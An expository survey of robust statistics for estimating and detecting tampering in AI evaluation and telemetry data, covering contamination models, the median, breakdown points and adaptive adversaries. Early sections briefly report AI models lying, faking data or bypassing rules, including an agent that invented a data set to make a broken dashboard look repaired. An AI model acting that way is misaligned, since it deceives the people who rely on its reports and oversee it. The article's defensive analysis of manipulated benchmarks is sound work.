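# Robust statistics for detecting manipulated evaluation and telemetry data in AI systems

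## What counts as manipulated data, and what can statistics do about it?

Robust statistics deals with data that do not quite fit the assumptions of the analysis, either because some entries are wrong or because the assumed distribution was only an approximation. Ronchetti (2020), in *The main contributions of robust statistics to statistical science*, describes its goal as procedures that stay reliable, and reasonably efficient, under small deviations of this kind. Statisticians built the field mostly with honest mistakes in mind, but its results also apply when someone falsifies entries on purpose. This matters for judging AI systems because most evidence about them comes as records that an interested party could have written or altered.

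### The records, and who might falsify them

A record is one entry in the data. On Chatbot Arena (since renamed Arena), a public website that ranks language models, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two randomly chosen, anonymous models, and votes for the better answer. Each vote is a record. Other examples are a test run that a program grades as a pass or a fail, and the score that a judge, often a second language model, gives to an answer. Telemetry is the data that a running system sends back about itself, such as log lines, request or error counts, and device readings.

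People manipulate different records for different reasons. A developer gains customers from a high rank, and two studies from January 2025 estimated how many dishonest votes it would take to change a model's rank on Chatbot Arena. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) put the number in the hundreds, while *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) put it at a few thousand. The site's operators said at the time that they knew of no actual attempt. An intruder in a computer network wants the logs to mislead whoever investigates. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a proposal for automated investigation of break-ins, points out that a cloud provider faithfully logs text the intruder chose, such as the names of stored files, so the intruder in effect writes part of the log. Someone who distributes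 malicious software wants it to be used. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that picks software libraries by their recorded success rates. An adversary misleads it by reporting false failures for the secure libraries and false successes for a malicious one.

The AI system can also be the source of the false records. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports on models that had lied, faked data or bypassed rules (Paganini, 2026, *OpenAI admits its models lie to cover their own mistakes*). In a telemetry case from February 2026, a user complained that an agent called CofounderGPT had invented a data set to make a broken dashboard look repaired. The case is reported in Common Dreams' *‘Caught Red-Handed’* (2026), an article on a British study that gathered nearly 700 such incidents from users' posts on X, so the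 evidence is a user's account rather than a controlled experiment.

A workable test is to count a record as false if an honest run of the stated procedure would not have produced it. If a voter works out which model is which and votes for their employer's model regardless of the answers, that vote is false even though the website logged the click correctly. The mathematical problem is the same whether or not the corruption is intentional, and *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2025) lists both a data curator's mistakes and deliberate poisoning as causes of it.

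Contamination here means false records in the data. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the word for test questions that ended up in a model's training data. In that case every record may be true, because the model did give those answers and the grader graded them accurately. The mistake is to infer from the score how well the model would do on new questions. A new set of questions might fix this, but discarding or down-weighting records will not. Those methods might help when records are falsified, whereas new questions do not help if the same person can alter the new results too.

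### Three tasks

An analyst with a suspect data set may have any of three goals. The first is estimation, which means recovering the true value, such as a pass rate or a typical response time, despite the false records. The second is detection, which means deciding whether anyone tampered with the data. The third is identifying the false records, either to delete them or to trace whoever wrote them.

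Estimation does not require first detecting the tampering or finding and removing the false records. Suppose that typical response times are around 200 milliseconds (ms) and an adversary replaces one of a thousand honest readings with a false one of 201 ms. No statistical test will find the false reading, but it does almost no harm, because any sensible average will still be right to within a fraction of a millisecond. Many false records that blend in can together do some harm, and much of the theory is about how much.

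Detection can also succeed when estimation fails. *LLM-enabled Applications* recommends comparing the events a client program sent with those that reached the analysis. A gap between the counts suggests tampering or loss, but it doesn't show what the missing events contained. The same work suggests looking for a single account that supplies, for instance, 90% of a tool's bad outcomes. This check does identify suspect records, but an honest heavy user with a real problem would look much the same.

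Which task matters depends on the analyst's purpose. An engineer who wants to know whether a service has slowed down doesn't need to find the culprit, but a regulator who suspects a developer of doctoring its safety tests probably does.

### The mean, the median and the influence of one record

Two invented data sets serve as running examples. Data set A holds 1,000 pass/fail test runs, 600 of them recorded as passes, and an adversary may have replaced up to 50 of the records. Data set B holds 1,000 response times. Its clean distribution, from which honest records come, is normal (a bell curve) with a mean of 200 ms and a standard deviation of 20 ms.

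The mean is the sum of the values divided by their number. If someone replaces one of the thousand readings in B, a genuine reading of about 200 ms, with a false one of 1,000,000 ms, the sum rises by about 999,800 ms and the mean by about 999.8 ms, from roughly 200 to roughly 1,200. The service then looks six times slower, and a larger false value would make it look slower still.

The median is the middle value of the sorted readings (for 1,000 readings, the average of the 500th and 501st). The false reading affects it only through its rank, so 1,000,000 ms has the same effect as 300 ms. If the false reading replaces one from the lower half, the middle moves up by one position. Near the centre of B, about 20 readings fall within each millisecond, so this raises the median by about 0.05 ms.

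John Tukey, the American statistician whose work opened the field, had a way of drawing this difference as a curve. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, gives the formula. Take an estimate T computed from n − 1 records, add one more record with the value x, and multiply the change by n:

SC(x) = n · [T(x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, x) − T(x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

For the mean, this sensitivity curve is x minus the mean of the other records, a straight line that rises without limit. For the median of B, it levels off at about 25 ms on either side. The influence function is the curve's theoretical counterpart and describes the effect of a vanishingly small share of records at x on the whole distribution. Ronchetti says a bounded influence function is crucial for robustness against small deviations.

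The curves also show that, in exchange for its protection, the median is more sensitive than the mean to ordinary readings. For a reading of 210 ms, the median's curve is at 25 and the mean's is at 10. When there are no false records, the median of B typically differs from the true value by about 0.8 ms and the mean by about 0.6 ms.

Statisticians use the breakdown point, the smallest share of false records that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth, because the influence of one record is a poor guide to the combined effect of many. A single false record is enough to do this to the mean, so its breakdown point is 1 in 1,000 for B and shrinks towards zero as the data grow. The median's breakdown point is one half, so an adversary would need to falsify 500 of the 1,000 readings in B to move it as far as they like.

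This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. With 499 enormous false readings, the median of B has not broken down, but it falls among the largest genuine readings, near 260 ms, and is useless as a description of the service. Huber, who helped introduce the breakdown point for finite samples, thought that insisting uncritically on a value near 50% was as foolish as uncritically using a method whose value is below 5%.

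In data set A, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0 makes the mean equal to the pass rate, 60%. With only two possible values, no record can lie far outside the others, and one false record moves the rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. The median is just "pass", so it doesn't help, and neither does trimming, because a false pass looks exactly like a true one. The analyst can still bound the honest pass rate by counting. If the adversary turned 50 fails into passes, the honest runs had 550 passes; if they turned 50 passes into fails, the honest runs had 650. The honest pass rate was therefore between 55% and 65%, a range the analyst can calculate without detecting tampering or identifying suspect records.

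Bounded records are not always safe. A vote on Chatbot Arena can take only a few values, but researchers at MIT and IBM found that removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed which model came first, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. In both votes, the leading model had lost to a far weaker one. Nobody claimed that the votes were false. But a rank can change even when the underlying score barely moves, so the harm one record can do depends on the question being asked as well as on the estimate.

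### Sampling error, bias and total variation distance

Even unmanipulated data give a slightly wrong answer, because a different thousand runs would have come out a little differently. This sampling error shrinks as the data grow. For A, it is typically about 1.5 percentage points, and with 100,000 runs it would be about 0.15. Bias is error that pushes in a consistent direction and does not average out. If an adversary controls 5% of the records and turns fails into passes, the pass rate comes out up to 5 points too high, whether there are a thousand runs or 100,000.

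The median of B shows the same split. Suppose the adversary replaces the 50 lowest readings with very high ones. The middle of the list now falls where the 55th percentile of the honest readings used to be, at about 202.5 ms. That bias of 2.5 ms stays put however many readings arrive, provided the adversary keeps a 5% share, while the sampling error of 0.8 ms falls away. Kamath states the general result for normal data with a standard deviation of 1. With probability at least 95%, the median's error is at most a constant times

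1/√n + ε

where n is the number of records and ε, the contamination fraction, is the share of them that the adversary controls. (The result holds for ε below one third.) The first term is sampling error. Kamath calls the second the cost of contamination, and no estimator can improve on either by more than a constant factor. This means that the usual remedy for uncertain results, collecting more data, eventually stops working, and that an error bar computed from sampling error alone can be very narrow and still miss the truth.

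A cleverer estimator can't remove the second term because two different distributions can look too similar to someone who sees only records. In *Lecture 15*, notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, Bahng and Zhang (2026) define the total variation distance between two distributions as the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For a system that passes half its runs and one that passes a share of 1/2 + ε, the distance is ε. An equivalent definition in the notes is more useful here. If draws from the two distributions are paired so that they agree as often as possible, the distance is the probability that they still disagree. It is therefore also, roughly, the share of records that an adversary must change to make one distribution look like the other.

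True pass rates of 55% and 60% are at distance 0.05, so an adversary who replaces 50 of 1,000 records can make a system with a true pass rate of 55% yield records like those in A. For B, services with true means of 200 ms and 202.5 ms are also at a distance of almost exactly 0.05. An analyst who sees 1,000 readings in a perfect bell curve around 200 ms, and who grants that 5% of them may be false, cannot rule out a true mean of 202.5 ms. No calculation on the data can separate the two cases, because they produce the same data.

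The mean can change greatly even when the distribution changes little in total variation. One false reading of 1,000,000 ms in B changes the distribution of the readings by only 0.001 but changes the mean by 1,000 ms. Whether the median is a better estimate of the true mean depends on what the analyst is willing to assume about the clean distribution. The median works in B only because that distribution is symmetric. If one request in a thousand really does take 1,000,000 ms, the reading is genuine, the true mean is about 1,200 ms, and the median of 200 ms is far too low. Bahng and Zhang state more generally that, with no assumptions about the clean distribution, corrupting even 1% of the records makes it impossible to estimate the mean.

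### Where the field came from

Ronchetti dates the systematic study of such questions to three works of the 1960s. In 1960 Tukey compared two measures of spread, the standard deviation and the mean absolute deviation, on a normal distribution mixed with a little of another one three times as wide. The standard deviation is better on purely normal data, but Kafadar (2003), in *John Tukey and Robustness*, reports that about 2 wide records in 1,000 are enough to reverse the order (Tukey printed a figure ten times too high, which Peter Huber corrected). Huber's 1964 paper supplied the first general theory, as a game in which nature picks the distribution of the bad records and the statistician picks the estimator whose worst case is least bad. Frank Hampel added the breakdown point and the influence function in his 1968 thesis, and a general definition of robustness in 1971. Hampel (1992), in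 *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, called Huber's paper the founding work of a "stability theory of statistical procedures" and attributed the name "robust statistics" to historical accident. Huber's game assumes that the distribution of bad records is chosen without looking at the sample, but a person who falsifies test results or logs may well have read the honest records first.

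## What is the attacker assumed to be able to do?

Every guarantee in robust statistics depends on an assumption about what the adversary can do. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) classifies the usual assumptions by whether the adversary sees the honest records before acting, and whether they can add false records, remove honest ones, or do both. An adversary who commits to the corruption before the sample is drawn is called oblivious, and one who sees the sample first is called adaptive. An oblivious adversary can still know a lot. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) allows theirs to know the analyst's method and the clean distribution, but not the particular records in the sample.

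### Five models of contamination

In what follows, P is the clean distribution and n is the number of records. In Huber contamination, the adversary picks a distribution Q in advance, and every record is then an independent draw from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ

The false records can take any values, but they cannot respond to the honest ones.

Under total variation contamination, the adversary can replace P with any distribution P′ within total variation distance ε of it, and the analyst gets independent draws from P′. By the pairing of draws described earlier, this is equivalent to letting the adversary alter each record based on its own value but not on the other records, with at most a fraction ε of records altered on average. The adversary can therefore target particular honest records, for instance by turning only slow readings into fast ones.

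Removal-only contamination can be oblivious or adaptive. In the oblivious form, a fixed rule drops a fraction ε of the records before they reach the analyst, who then sees draws from P conditional on an event of probability 1 − ε. In the adaptive form, the adversary reads all n records and deletes up to εn of them.

The malicious noise model comes from learning theory, where the records are labelled examples and the aim is to predict the labels of new ones. The records arrive in sequence. Each is genuine with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise the adversary writes it, knowing the earlier records but not the later ones.

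Under strong contamination, the adversary sees the whole honest sample, knows the method, and can replace up to εn of the n records, of their choice, with anything. Learning theorists call this "nasty noise".

| Model | What the adversary sees first | What they may do | Who picks the affected records | A case that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination | None of the sample | Add | Chance | Bot accounts cast 5% of a leaderboard's votes by a fixed recipe |
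| Total variation contamination | None of the sample, though the rule can react to each record's own value | Add, remove or replace | The adversary, by a rule fixed in advance | A doctored logging library rewrites some timeouts as normal response times |
| Removal only | Nothing (oblivious) or the whole sample (adaptive) | Remove | The adversary | A developer leaves some failed runs out of a report |
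| Malicious noise | The earlier records | Replace | Chance | A platform assigns answers to graders at random, and 5% of the graders take bribes |
| Strong contamination (nasty noise) | The whole sample | Replace | The adversary | A developer reads all 1,000 results of a safety test and edits 50 before handing them over |

For data set A, with 600 passes in 1,000 recorded runs and an ε of 5%, the range of 55% to 65% found earlier for the honest pass rate assumes strong contamination. Under Huber contamination, about 50 records are false and the other 950 are an ordinary honest sample containing between 550 and 600 passes. Sampling error aside, the honest rate then lies between 57.9% and 63.2%, a range about half as wide. Malicious noise gives the same range, because an adversary who can't choose which records to replace will often put a false pass in place of a real one. If the adversary can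 only remove records, about 53 runs are missing, and the honest rate lies between 57% and 62%.

The factor of two is fairly general. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) studied how many records an analyst needs to decide which of two known distributions the honest records came from, in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*. They found that, up to a constant factor, total variation contamination at level ε never requires more records than Huber contamination at level 2ε, and that a similar relation holds for removal. The choice of model still matters, because they also found cases in which a slight rise in ε greatly increases the number of records needed.

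A method that withstands strong contamination also withstands the weaker kinds, with a small allowance. Bahng and Zhang show this for total variation contamination with the same pairing of draws. Wherever an honest record differs from its partner from P′, the strong adversary replaces it with that partner, which leaves exactly a sample from P′. The number of replacements varies by chance. With 1,000 records and an ε of 5%, it can average 50 and will typically differ from that by about 7, so the adversary may need more than the 50 replacements it is allowed. The number almost never exceeds 2εn, so a method that withstands strong contamination at 2ε is safe.

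### Authors use the names loosely

Papers do not always use these names consistently. Bahng and Zhang define strong contamination and say it is "also known as Huber contamination", but later in the same notes they list the mixture model separately, as the weakest of three models. Diakonikolas and Kane distinguish the two models, as do Canonne and colleagues. Confusing them in data set A would mean reporting a range of 5 points instead of the correct 10.

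"Oblivious" and "adaptive" also have different meanings in different papers. Bahng and Zhang's oblivious adversary looks at each record before deciding whether to corrupt it, which is close to the total variation model. The oblivious adversary of Canonne and colleagues fixes the false values before the honest records exist, but may coordinate those values with each other. In Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, "adaptive" means only that a false outcome may depend on the other features of its own record. For example, a bribed grader might read one answer and then pick a false score for it. *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (2026) uses the same word for full strong contamination. Two guarantees of robustness to adaptive corruption may therefore cover very different attacks, and a reader can tell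 which attacks are covered only from the formal definitions.

### Does it matter whether the adversary has seen the data?

Some methods are far easier to manipulate if the adversary sees the data first, and an analyst often can't tell whether that happened. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) gives a deliberately artificial example of a test that answers "yes" if the number of passes in the sample is a multiple of 100. If a system passes half its runs, a large sample produces a "yes" about one time in a hundred. An adversary who has to commit to changes before seeing the data can hardly affect that rate, but one who can count the passes can get a "yes" every time by altering at most 50 records.

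Blanc, Lange and colleagues conjectured that random subsampling would repair any such method, and proved it for adversaries who only add records. They also showed that statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages, need no repair. As far as they knew, every method with a proof of robustness to adversarial corruption could be written as an algorithm of this kind.

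Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, a paper first released in 2024, proved the conjecture for all the kinds of corruption above. Start with a method that uses n records and withstands an oblivious adversary. Collect a larger pool of m records, let an adaptive adversary corrupt the pool under the same rules, pick n records from it uniformly at random, and run the method on those. The pool has to be of size

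m = O(n⁴ (ln d)² / τ⁴)

Here τ is the permitted discrepancy (Blanc and Valiant write ε for it). For any yes/no question about the output, such as whether the estimate is wrong by more than 2 points, the highest probability of a "yes" that the adaptive adversary can cause is within τ of the highest that the oblivious adversary can cause against the original method.

Here d is what Blanc and Valiant call the degree, the number of values a record can end up with under the rules, counting its honest value. For pass/fail records, d is 2. It is also 2 if the adversary can only remove records, because each record is either kept or removed. If the adversary can replace a 16-bit device reading with any other, d is 65,536. The formula contains only the logarithm of d, so the required pool is 256 times as large as for pass/fail records.

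Following this recipe exactly is impractical. Even ignoring the constant hidden in the O, a method that uses 100 pass/fail records would need a pool of about 480 billion for a τ of 0.1. This upper bound covers every possible method, so a particular method may need far less. Blanc and Valiant still advise practitioners who are unsure which adversary they face to try subsampling.

### Why subsampling works

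Subsampling takes away the adversary's ability to coordinate. In the multiple-of-100 test, they can still fix the number of passes in the pool, but they no longer control the number in the subsample. The proportion of false records stays the same on average, so if 5% of the pool is false, about 5% of the subsample will be too, although Bahng and Zhang's informal account suggests that subsampling thins them out.

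Blanc and Valiant use coin flips to show that, in general, an adversary who sees the data can produce results that no single oblivious corruption can. Suppose the honest records are flips of a fair coin and the adversary may change half of them. After seeing the pool, the adversary flips the coins showing the rarer side, so the pool becomes all heads or all tails with equal probability. Two records drawn from this pool always match. Under a single oblivious corruption, the records would be independent draws from one distribution, and if that distribution gives both heads and tails, two draws will sometimes differ.

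However, an oblivious adversary could toss a coin in private and then commit to "always heads" or "always tails", which would produce exactly the same pairs. Choosing between two plans at random can't work better than the stronger plan, and the original method already withstands both.

The proof shows that subsampling reduces every adaptive adversary to a lottery of this kind, up to a small error. The first step is to reveal up to s randomly chosen records from the corrupted pool. The records can depend on each other only to a limited extent, so once s is around n² ln d / τ², we can choose how many to reveal so that n further records, drawn at random, are almost independent. If the pool is large enough, the revealed records also carry little information about the honest values of the rest, so the n further records look like something an oblivious adversary could have produced. This second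 step requires the pool size m to be about n² ln d / τ² times s, which gives the n⁴ (ln d)² / τ⁴ in the theorem.

An oblivious adversary is in effect one from whom the analyst has hidden the data. If seeing the records gains the adversary at most τ once the analyst subsamples from a large pool, then hiding them protects the analyst little more than a larger pool would, as Blanc and Valiant themselves conclude. The analyst must still hide the random draw. An adversary who knows in advance which n of the m records will count can direct the whole corruption budget at those, and can falsify every one if n is smaller than εm.

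The theorem shows that each adaptive attack is equivalent to its oblivious counterpart. Adaptive removal is equivalent to oblivious removal, and strong contamination is equivalent to total variation contamination. Malicious noise lies between Huber contamination and its adaptive version, so it is equivalent to both. But the theorem does not show that strong contamination is equivalent to Huber contamination, and no amount of subsampling would shrink the 10-point range in data set A to 5 points.

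### Where seeing the data still helps

The larger pool is sometimes necessary. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate how many devices report to a service, and each log line comes from one of them at random. The analyst can use repeats to estimate the number, because the fewer devices there are, the sooner one tends to appear twice. If there could be up to M devices, roughly √M lines are enough, even when an oblivious adversary suppresses some of the lines. But an adaptive adversary can find and delete the repeats, and Blanc and Valiant prove that the analyst then needs roughly M lines. With a million possible devices, that means a million lines instead of a thousand, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

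Canonne and colleagues found a gap in a problem closer to routine monitoring, called Gaussian mean testing. Each record consists of k measurements, and under normal conditions these are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The analyst wants to know whether the list of k means has moved by a distance of at least α, in any direction. With no false records, about √k/α² records are enough, and the analyst only has to check whether the average record is unusually far from zero. Against an adaptive adversary, the number needed is about

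max(√k/α², kε²/α⁴)

When α and ε are both near 1/√k, with ε somewhat smaller because the test is otherwise impossible, the analyst needs about k^1.5 records against an oblivious adversary and about k² against an adaptive one. In this range, if n records are enough against the oblivious adversary, the analyst needs about n^(4/3) against the adaptive one. For k = 100, that is roughly 1,000 records compared with 10,000, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The gap remains even if the adaptive adversary can only add records, so it comes from the adversary's ability to see the data, not the ability to remove records.

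Canonne and colleagues suggest that, where such a gap exists, keeping the data secret could be a partial defence against people who tamper with training data. Their own results make this look less useful in practice. Estimating the means, rather than testing whether they have moved, takes about k/α² records against either adversary. For testing, secrecy seems to help only analysts with unlimited computing time. Canonne and colleagues give a fast test that needs no more records than the adaptive formula, and strong evidence that no fast test can do better, even under Huber contamination.

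In other problems, seeing the data gives the adversary almost no advantage. Vallinayagam and colleagues found that when the analyst only has to choose between two fully specified distributions, seeing the data helps the adversary no more than a slightly larger ε would.

The most extreme separation between oblivious and adaptive adversaries arises when records can take infinitely many values, so that the ln d in the theorem is infinite. The task is to learn the whole clean distribution to within a total variation distance proportional to ε. *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (2024) showed that any family of distributions that can be learned from honest data can still be learned when an oblivious adversary adds records, although some families cannot be learned when the adversary removes records. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie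 and Kamath (2025) constructed a family that can be learned from honest data but not when an adaptive adversary adds records, however many records the analyst collects. Their adversary makes two distributions look alike by adding records to a sample of the first that resemble the telltale records of the second, instead of deleting those telltale records from a sample of the second.

This does not contradict Blanc and Valiant, because their bound becomes infinite in such a case. Lechner and colleagues also call their own problem "somewhat contrived". Every record in a computer has a finite length, so ln d is finite, but it may still be large. If the adversary can freely rewrite a log line of 1,000 bytes, the bound on the pool is 64 million times the bound for pass/fail records.

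### Malicious noise against nasty noise

Malicious and nasty noise differ mainly in who picks the affected records. In a grading scheme, malicious noise corresponds to bribed graders who receive answers at random, and nasty noise to an insider who can edit any grade. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, asked how much this matters to a learner that has to finish in a reasonable (polynomial) time. The learner sees examples labelled yes or no and has to predict the labels of new ones.

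If the learner must handle any distribution of examples, it matters little whether the noise is malicious or nasty. Whenever a fast method can learn under malicious noise, another fast method can learn under nasty noise at the same noise rate, with an error larger by at most roughly that rate. The proof uses Huber and total variation contamination as intermediate models and applies Blanc and Valiant's theorem.

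If the distribution of examples is fixed and known, the gap between malicious and nasty noise can be arbitrarily large. For example, there is a learning problem that a fast method can solve under malicious noise at some rate, but no fast method can reach even 51% accuracy (guessing gives 50%) under nasty noise at a hundredth of that rate. This result assumes that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Few people would doubt this assumption, since most of cryptography depends on it, but the learning problems behind the result are artificial.

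This is consistent with the subsampling theorem, which only compares adversaries who are allowed to make the same kinds of change. Malicious noise is equivalent to adding records, while a nasty adversary can also remove the honest records that would expose the added ones. If an example appears twice with opposite labels, at least one copy must be false, and a well-designed learner can use such pairs to work out what a malicious adversary is doing.

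Many methods ignore contradictory examples. Blanc, Huang and colleagues define this class as learners whose output stays the same if someone adds the same example once with each label. If a fast learner in this class tolerates malicious noise at some rate, then some fast learner tolerates nasty noise at just under half that rate. Under the same cryptographic assumption, one half is the best possible factor in general. With unlimited computing time, the large gap between the two kinds of noise disappears for all learners, because an exhaustive search for the rule that agrees with the most records gets an error proportional to the noise rate under either kind.

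## How closely can the true value be recovered?

If an adversary controls a known share ε of the records, no method can guarantee an error below a certain limit, however many records arrive. This is because the adversary can make different true values indistinguishable, as with the means of 200 ms and 202.5 ms in data set B. The full argument gives the value of this limit, and for normal data the plain median achieves it.

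### Two truths behind the same records

A quantity is identifiable if no two different values of it could have produced the same observed distribution. Suppose two possible clean distributions have means 5 ms apart, and an adversary can corrupt either one into the same observed distribution. No method can then tell which clean distribution is the true one, because its input is the same in both cases. Any single estimate it returns will be at least 2.5 ms from one of the two means. Collecting more records doesn't help, because they only make it possible to estimate the observed distribution more precisely.

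Under Huber contamination, the adversary needs false records Q₁ and Q₂ such that

(1 − ε)P₁ + εQ₁ = (1 − ε)P₂ + εQ₂

Rearranging gives (1 − ε)(P₁ − P₂) = ε(Q₂ − Q₁). The probabilities that Q₁ and Q₂ give to any event differ by at most 1, so the total variation distance between P₁ and P₂ is at most ε/(1 − ε). The adversary can make any pair within that distance identical after contamination by adding to each distribution the kinds of records that the other has more of. For response times, this means adding slow readings to the faster service and fast readings to the slower one.

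*Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) uses this condition to derive a general lower limit on error. It proves that no method's worst-case error can be of a smaller order than the modulus of continuity, which is the largest difference in the quantity of interest between any two permitted clean distributions within distance ε/(1 − ε) of each other.

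Under total variation contamination, the observed distribution must lie within ε of the true one. Two possible true distributions, P₁ and P₂, can therefore be up to 2ε apart and still produce the same observed distribution, such as an even mixture of the two, which lies halfway between them. Strong contamination has the same limit, apart from sampling error. If the adversary can only remove records, the limit falls to ε.

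These conditions explain why ε must be below 1/2 when the adversary can add or replace records. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, and both ε/(1 − ε) and 2ε reach 1 at ε = 1/2. When ε is at least 1/2, every pair of clean distributions satisfies the condition, so an analyst cannot rule out any of them from the records alone. The analyst then needs trusted records from elsewhere or has to settle for a list of candidates.

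The same reasoning also gives an upper bound on the error. If the analyst picks any clean distribution they consider possible that lies within ε of the observed one, it is within 2ε of the true clean distribution, which is also within ε of the observed one. Leaving sampling error aside, the estimate is then off by at most the largest gap between the true values under two indistinguishable clean distributions. The best possible guarantee is therefore between half that gap and the whole of it.

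### The median on data set B

For normal data, the true value can be recovered to within half the gap, and the median achieves this. In data set B with an ε of 5%, replacing the lowest readings with very high ones moves the median to the 55th percentile of the honest readings. With a standard deviation of 20 ms, that is 0.126 standard deviations, or 2.5 ms, above the true mean. No other replacement moves the median further.

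Two normal distributions with this standard deviation are at a distance of 2ε = 0.10 when their means are 0.251 standard deviations, or 5.0 ms, apart. The two-truths limit is half of that, 2.5 ms, so no method can guarantee a smaller error than the median does.

If the adversary can only add records, the honest ones make up 95% of the data. When all the false readings are very high, the median of the full data falls at the 52.6th percentile of the honest records (0.5/0.95), a shift of 1.3 ms. To find the limit on any estimator, the relevant total variation distance is ε/(1 − ε), or 0.053, and two normal distributions separated by that distance have means 2.6 ms apart. The median's worst-case shift is again exactly half the gap between the means.

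The error stays moderate even when ε is large. With added records, the median of B can be off by 6.4 ms at an ε of 20%, by 19 ms at 40% and by 41 ms at 49%, and the error becomes unlimited only at 50%. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) gives the general rule for ε between 20% and 50%. The best achievable bound on the squared error is of order σ² · log(1/(1 − 2ε)), where σ is the standard deviation.

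More data soon stops helping, because it reduces the sampling error but not the bias an adversary can cause by replacing a fixed share of the readings. In B, the median's typical sampling error is about 25/√n ms, which falls to 2.5 ms at 100 readings. Beyond that, the bias from replacing 5% of the readings exceeds the sampling error. For normal data in general, this happens once the number of replaced records exceeds about half the square root of n. That is 16 records out of 1,000 (1.6%), but only 500 out of a million (0.05%). An operator who wants the precision that a very large log seems to offer therefore has to worry about much smaller shares of false records than an operator with a small log.

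An analyst who knows ε can put both errors into one margin. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, give a bound for the median under Huber contamination that holds with 95% probability when n is large and ε small:

error ≤ √(2.1π) · (1.36/√n + ε) · σ

For the 1,000 readings in B, this bound is 4.8 ms, compared with 1.2 ms for the usual margin around the mean of honest data. With a million readings, the usual margin falls to 0.04 ms, but the robust bound falls only to 2.6 ms. The bound is conservative because added records can bias the median by only about half of the ε term. It also cannot be calculated without a value for ε, and Luo and Gao call the requirement to know ε unrealistic.

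### What has to be assumed about honest records

All the figures for B depend on the honest readings being normally distributed. Without any assumption about the clean distribution, even 1% of false records makes the mean impossible to estimate. Suppose a service answers 99% of requests in 200 ms and hangs for 1,000,000 ms on the rest, so that its true mean is about 10,200 ms. An adversary who replaces the slow 1% with readings of 200 ms makes it look exactly like a service that always takes 200 ms. The two services' true distributions are only 0.01 apart, but the slow requests could take any length of time, so the error in the mean has no limit.

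In a purer example from Diakonikolas and Kane, each distribution in a family has only one value that can repeat. That value occurs with probability ε and equals the mean. With honest data, the analyst can easily find the mean by waiting until some value appears twice. An adversary who changes the repeated readings to other values destroys all the information about the mean.

Bahng and Zhang's illustration of the point about 1% fails. It uses two normal distributions, one centred far to the left and the other far to the right. The distance between them is almost 1, and replacing 1% of the records can hide a distance of at most 0.02. An analyst would tell them apart by looking at where 99% of the readings lie. An adversary can do unlimited damage only by hiding or faking a rare and extreme part of the distribution.

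At the other extreme, if the analyst knows that every honest reading has the same value, the majority value is exactly right for any ε below one half. Realistic assumptions fall in between, and a common one is that the variance of the honest readings is at most σ². A pair of distributions in Bahng and Zhang's notes shows the error that remains possible under this assumption. In the first, every reading is 0. In the second, a share ε of the readings is 1/√ε and the rest are 0, so the mean is √ε and the variance is just under 1. The distance between the two is exactly ε. Scaled to B, one service always takes 200 ms, and the other takes 289 ms on 5% of requests and 200 ms on the rest, for a mean of 204.5 ms. An adversary who replaces the slow readings can make the data from the two services identical.

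The full limit comes from comparing two services whose rare readings lie on opposite sides of the usual value. Suppose one service takes 200 ms on 90% of requests and 266.7 ms on the other 10%, while a second takes 200 ms on 90% and 133.3 ms on the other 10%. Both have a standard deviation of 20 ms, and their means are 206.7 and 193.3 ms. An adversary who replaces 5% of the records can turn either into the same data set, with 90% of readings at 200 ms and 5% at each extreme. Any method then receives the same input in both cases, so its estimate is off by at least 6.7 ms in one of them. The table repeats the calculation for other values of ε.

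| Share of records replaced (ε) | Unavoidable error if honest readings are normal | Unavoidable error if only the standard deviation (20 ms) is known |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 ms | 0.9 ms |
| 1% | 0.5 ms | 2.9 ms |
| 5% | 2.5 ms | 6.7 ms |
| 20% | 10.5 ms | 16.3 ms |

When the share of false records, ε, is small, the error is of order εσ for normal data and √ε · σ for data with bounded variance. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the first error by a factor of 100 but the second only by a factor of 10. As a result, assuming only bounded variance increases the error by the largest factor when there is little tampering.

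Bounding the variance by σ² limits how far an adversary can move the mean. To move it by Δ using only a share ε of the readings, the adversary must shift those readings by Δ/ε on average. This contributes about ε · (Δ/ε)², or Δ²/ε, to the variance. Since the variance can't exceed σ², the error Δ can't be much more than √ε · σ. The error is smaller for normal data because they have very few extreme readings, so the adversary has fewer to hide or imitate.

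The error rate changes under other assumptions about the clean data. If the clean distribution's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's and nothing else is assumed about its shape, Diakonikolas and Kane put the unavoidable error at order ε√(log(1/ε)) · σ, slightly worse than for normal data. Some honest data have tails so heavy that the variance is infinite. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (de Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) assumes only that the average of |x − mean|^(1+r) is finite, with r between 0 and 1. The error is then of order ε^(r/(1+r)), so at r = 0.5 it shrinks only as the cube root of ε.

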